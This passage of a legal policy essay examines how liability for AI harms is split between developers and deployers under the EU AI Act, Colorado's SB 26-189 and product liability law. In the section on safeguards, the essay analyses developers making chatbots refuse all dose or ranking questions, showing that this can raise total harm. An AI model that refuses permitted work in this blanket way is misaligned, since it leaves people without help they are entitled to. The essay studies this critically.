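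Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of the model, and its main measure of welfare excludes harm to consumers. A more basic limit for unauthorised use is that the model assumes the firm exposed to accidents negotiates with the provider. The recruiter's company has never negotiated with the developer of her chatbot, and the €20 she pays each month does not reflect what a biased ranking could cost her employer. Developers therefore have the weakest market incentive to invest in safety when employees choose the tool themselves.

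*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) gives a further reason not to rely on downstream companies alone. In its model, a general-purpose developer brings a technology to some level of safety, then a specialist company improves it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. If the law sets a low minimum safety standard for the specialist only, the developer can cut its safety effort, knowing the specialist will have to make up the difference.

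Suppose, in the simplest version of their model, that each unit of final safety brings in €4 million, which the two companies share equally, and that adding x units costs a company x² million euros.

| Legal minimum | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | €3 million | €3 million |
| 1.9 for the specialist only | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | €3.8 million | €0.19 million |
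| 1.1 for the developer, 2.2 for the specialist | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | €3.19 million | €3.19 million |

The product reached 2.0 without a minimum, but the minimum of 1.9 makes the final product less safe because it lets the developer stop investing. Minimums for both companies make the product safer and leave both better off, because each can count on the other's effort.

The result depends on the model. Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model, which simplifies costs and does not directly include competition and bargaining. Their model also concerns a specialist that improves the AI, whereas an employer whose staff secretly use a chatbot does not improve it. Still, the AI Act has a similar weakness if a developer can leave the high-risk duties to whoever changes the chatbot's purpose.

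### Whether the AI Act rewards restrictions or paperwork

A developer might train its chatbot to decline to rank job applicants, but call it an assistant for any task on its website and not mention recruitment in its terms. Another developer's chatbot might rank applicants for anyone who asks, even though every page of its documentation excludes recruitment. Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the first chatbot would be more likely to count as high-risk, although the second would do more harm.

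This is because all the evidence the European Commission lists there consists of texts. The first developer could argue that high-risk use is hardly feasible if its chatbot reliably declines such requests, and feasibility matters under the paragraph. It could also describe the restriction in its technical documentation. But the draft does not require the second developer to add such a restriction.

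Three law firms have focused on how providers describe their systems. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* suggests that providers of broadly applicable systems may want to revisit their sales materials and terms. WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises providers to draft these texts carefully and avoid language that promotes high-risk uses. In Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments*, the lawyer Wesley Horion says that the guidelines make product design especially important, as well as documentation, but his reason is that a provider's description of its system will determine the system's legal status.

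Consistent paperwork still has some value, because a developer that excludes recruitment in all its documents cannot advertise its chatbot to HR departments, and fewer recruiters may think of using it. The final guidelines could go further by treating a chatbot that readily performs an excluded task as evidence that the exclusion is not genuine.

Even this incentive would weaken if a court accepted a view set out in DLA Piper (2026), that the user of a general-purpose system defines its intended purpose and may therefore take on the provider's duties under Article 25. A developer would then gain little from either restrictions or careful wording. But the view is hard to defend as a general rule, because the Act's definition of intended purpose refers to the use the provider intends.

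The exception in Article 25(2) rewards disclaimers more plainly, because a developer that has ruled out high-risk use does not have to help a new provider. The text published by the AI Act Service Desk does not also require the developer to try to prevent such use. The July 2026 amendments made the disclaimer more valuable by specifying the help that the developer can avoid giving. A developer can add the disclaimer to its terms for almost nothing, whereas a filter for job applications costs money and annoys customers.

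### Colorado's exemption for chatbots with a usage policy

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* creates a similar incentive. It covers decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as employment, lending and health care, and regulates technology that materially influences them, including by ranking people. But it exempts a tool that communicates in natural language if nobody marketed, configured or intended it for such decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its output for them.

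The law firm ZwillGen concludes that most general-purpose chatbots will fall outside the Act, as long as companies configure and govern them properly. The exemption does not expressly require the developer to enforce its policy. The recruiter's chatbot might not qualify, however, because the first condition covers tools "intended by a person" for a consequential decision, and she intended it for one. A court might read the phrase as referring only to whoever supplies or sets up the tool, since otherwise one user's intention could remove the exemption.

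If the exemption applies, the applicant loses the notice, explanation and human review that the Act would otherwise give him. He can still sue the company for discrimination under existing law.

When a regulated tool influenced a discriminatory decision, the same statute requires courts to divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. Under this section, a developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool as the developer intended, documented or marketed it, among other things. The developer is therefore not liable under the section for misuse, even if it was foreseeable, so the section gives developers no reason to make misuse harder. The Act leaves product liability law unchanged. Colorado has deliberately allocated liability at least for discrimination, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* claims that no jurisdiction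 has yet done so for AI agents.

### Safeguards or refusals

Product liability gives developers a better incentive, because it covers foreseeable misuse and a warning alone is seldom enough to avoid liability. If the developer of the AI the nurse used faces claims for wrong doses, it can reduce them by adding a calculator program or by making the AI refuse every question about doses, which is probably cheaper.

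A refusal ends the developer's liability but may not prevent the injury. Suppose that nurses ask a chatbot 100,000 dose questions a year and it gets 10 wrong. After the developer makes it refuse, half of the questions go to a worse chatbot that gets one in 1,000 wrong. The nurses answer the other half in their heads and get one in 5,000 wrong. The first developer's errors fall from 10 to none, while the total rises to 60. (The figures are again invented, and with a better alternative the total could fall.)

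The second chatbot's developer can also be liable, which limits the problem if claims against that developer are realistic. Claims may not be realistic if the developer is a small foreign company with no assets, or if nobody records which chatbot the nurse used. A hospital can help by offering an approved dose calculator, so that nurses have a safe alternative when a chatbot refuses.

For the recruiter, partial help may work better than a refusal. The chatbot could put each applicant's qualifications and experience into a table, decline to rank the applicants, and explain why. She would still save time, although she would have to compare them herself. But product liability gives the developer no reason to design the chatbot this way.

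### Proposals for dividing liability

Several recent proposals would place more liability on developers. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that courts should examine a developer's design choices through a claim for defective design, instead of asking what went on inside the AI system. It would treat a risk as unforeseeable only if neither the developer's reasonable inquiry nor the system's own processing revealed it. A developer whose logs or internal assessments showed a danger would count as having known about it. The requirement of reasonable inquiry removes most of the incentive to avoid looking for risks, an incentive that some liability rules give employers.

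*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that invented legal citations are a foreseeable engineering risk if they result predictably from a model's architecture and its input. It suggests that claims against developers may become viable, and cites *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York trial court let claims about algorithmic design proceed. For now, it holds the lawyer who signs the filing responsible. The foreseeability argument also applies to lawyers, who cannot claim to be surprised by a well-known failure.

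The case for stronger deployer liability starts from the employer's responsibility for its staff. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, considers a rule under which deployers absorb all the blame for an AI system. A company could not then escape blame by pointing to its AI agent's autonomy, just as it cannot by pointing to a human employee's, and it would have less reason to replace staff with software. This argument is persuasive when a company has chosen the agent, but a company that banned it has not replaced anyone and is usually liable for the employee's carelessness anyway.

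The same study also gives an older argument for holding developers liable. In 1944 Justice Traynor of the California Supreme Court wrote that manufacturers can insure the risk of injury and spread its cost among the public through their prices. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* argues that this holds for most companies that train or deploy AI. The argument is weaker if insurers exclude generative AI from their policies.

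Most writers who favour shared liability base it on what each party can do. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, proposes two criteria: how well a party could have prevented the harm, and whether it has the resources to put things right. He prefers these to culpability because everyone involved with an autonomous agent can blame the agent. The developer does well on both criteria when the overdose results from an arithmetic error, as does the hospital when the cause is an understaffed ward. The nurse could have prevented the overdose but could not pay for the harm, which supports the German and French limits on what an employer can recover from her.

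*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) advocates strict, limited and exclusive liability for developers. "Exclusive" means nobody else would pay. But the proposal covers only a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, so it would change nothing for the recruiter or the nurse.

A safe harbour would protect developers that meet a recognised standard. *Operational Agency* proposes a version in which, if a user deliberately gets round robust and reasonable safeguards, a court could treat the user's act as an unforeseeable cause for which the developer is not liable, though the defence is not absolute. The defence would not apply to the recruiter's plain request, because she evaded her employer's rule and not the developer's safeguards. It might apply if the chatbot refused and she then disguised the ranking as a training exercise. This gives developers a better incentive than the exception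 in Article 25(2), because they can use the defence only if they have built safeguards.

Colorado's legislature rejected a general safe harbour, so complying with its Act is no defence under other laws. Until 2030, however, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation that seems correctable. A complete defence for meeting a standard would suit developers, but it would give them little reason to do more, and standards for chatbots may soon be out of date.

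### Privacy, open models and small companies

A chatbot cannot warn the recruiter about her 200 applications unless software examines what she has pasted. Critics can reasonably call this surveillance, especially as people also use these accounts for private matters. But the developer already has to process the text to answer her, and it can warn her without storing the result or telling anyone else. Reporting her to her employer would be much more intrusive, and the developer might report the wrong people, since it cannot tell a forbidden ranking from a permitted one.

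Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have fewer options. They cannot show a warning on someone else's computer or update a copy they do not control, and users can remove safeguards trained into the model. Making these developers liable for every later use could stop them from publishing models. It would be fairer to hold them to what they can do before release, such as testing for bias, and to expect warnings and logs from whoever runs the model as a service. The AI Act makes only a limited allowance, exempting open-source tools and components from the suppliers' duty in Article 25(4) but not open-source general-purpose models.

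The same duty can be much harder for a small company to afford than for OpenAI. In Tsoy's model, strict minimum standards raise safety but reduce profits, and could drive the provider out of the market or slow adoption. Laufer and colleagues warn that placing every requirement on the companies that adapt a model could burden smaller firms.

Tsoy finds that the return on the provider's investment in safety grows with the number of firms it serves, because one improvement helps all of them. This is an argument for placing common safeguards with the model's developer. Where liability would be too heavy, Tsoy considers subsidising the provider's safety work, which could be partly funded by a tax on the companies that benefit.
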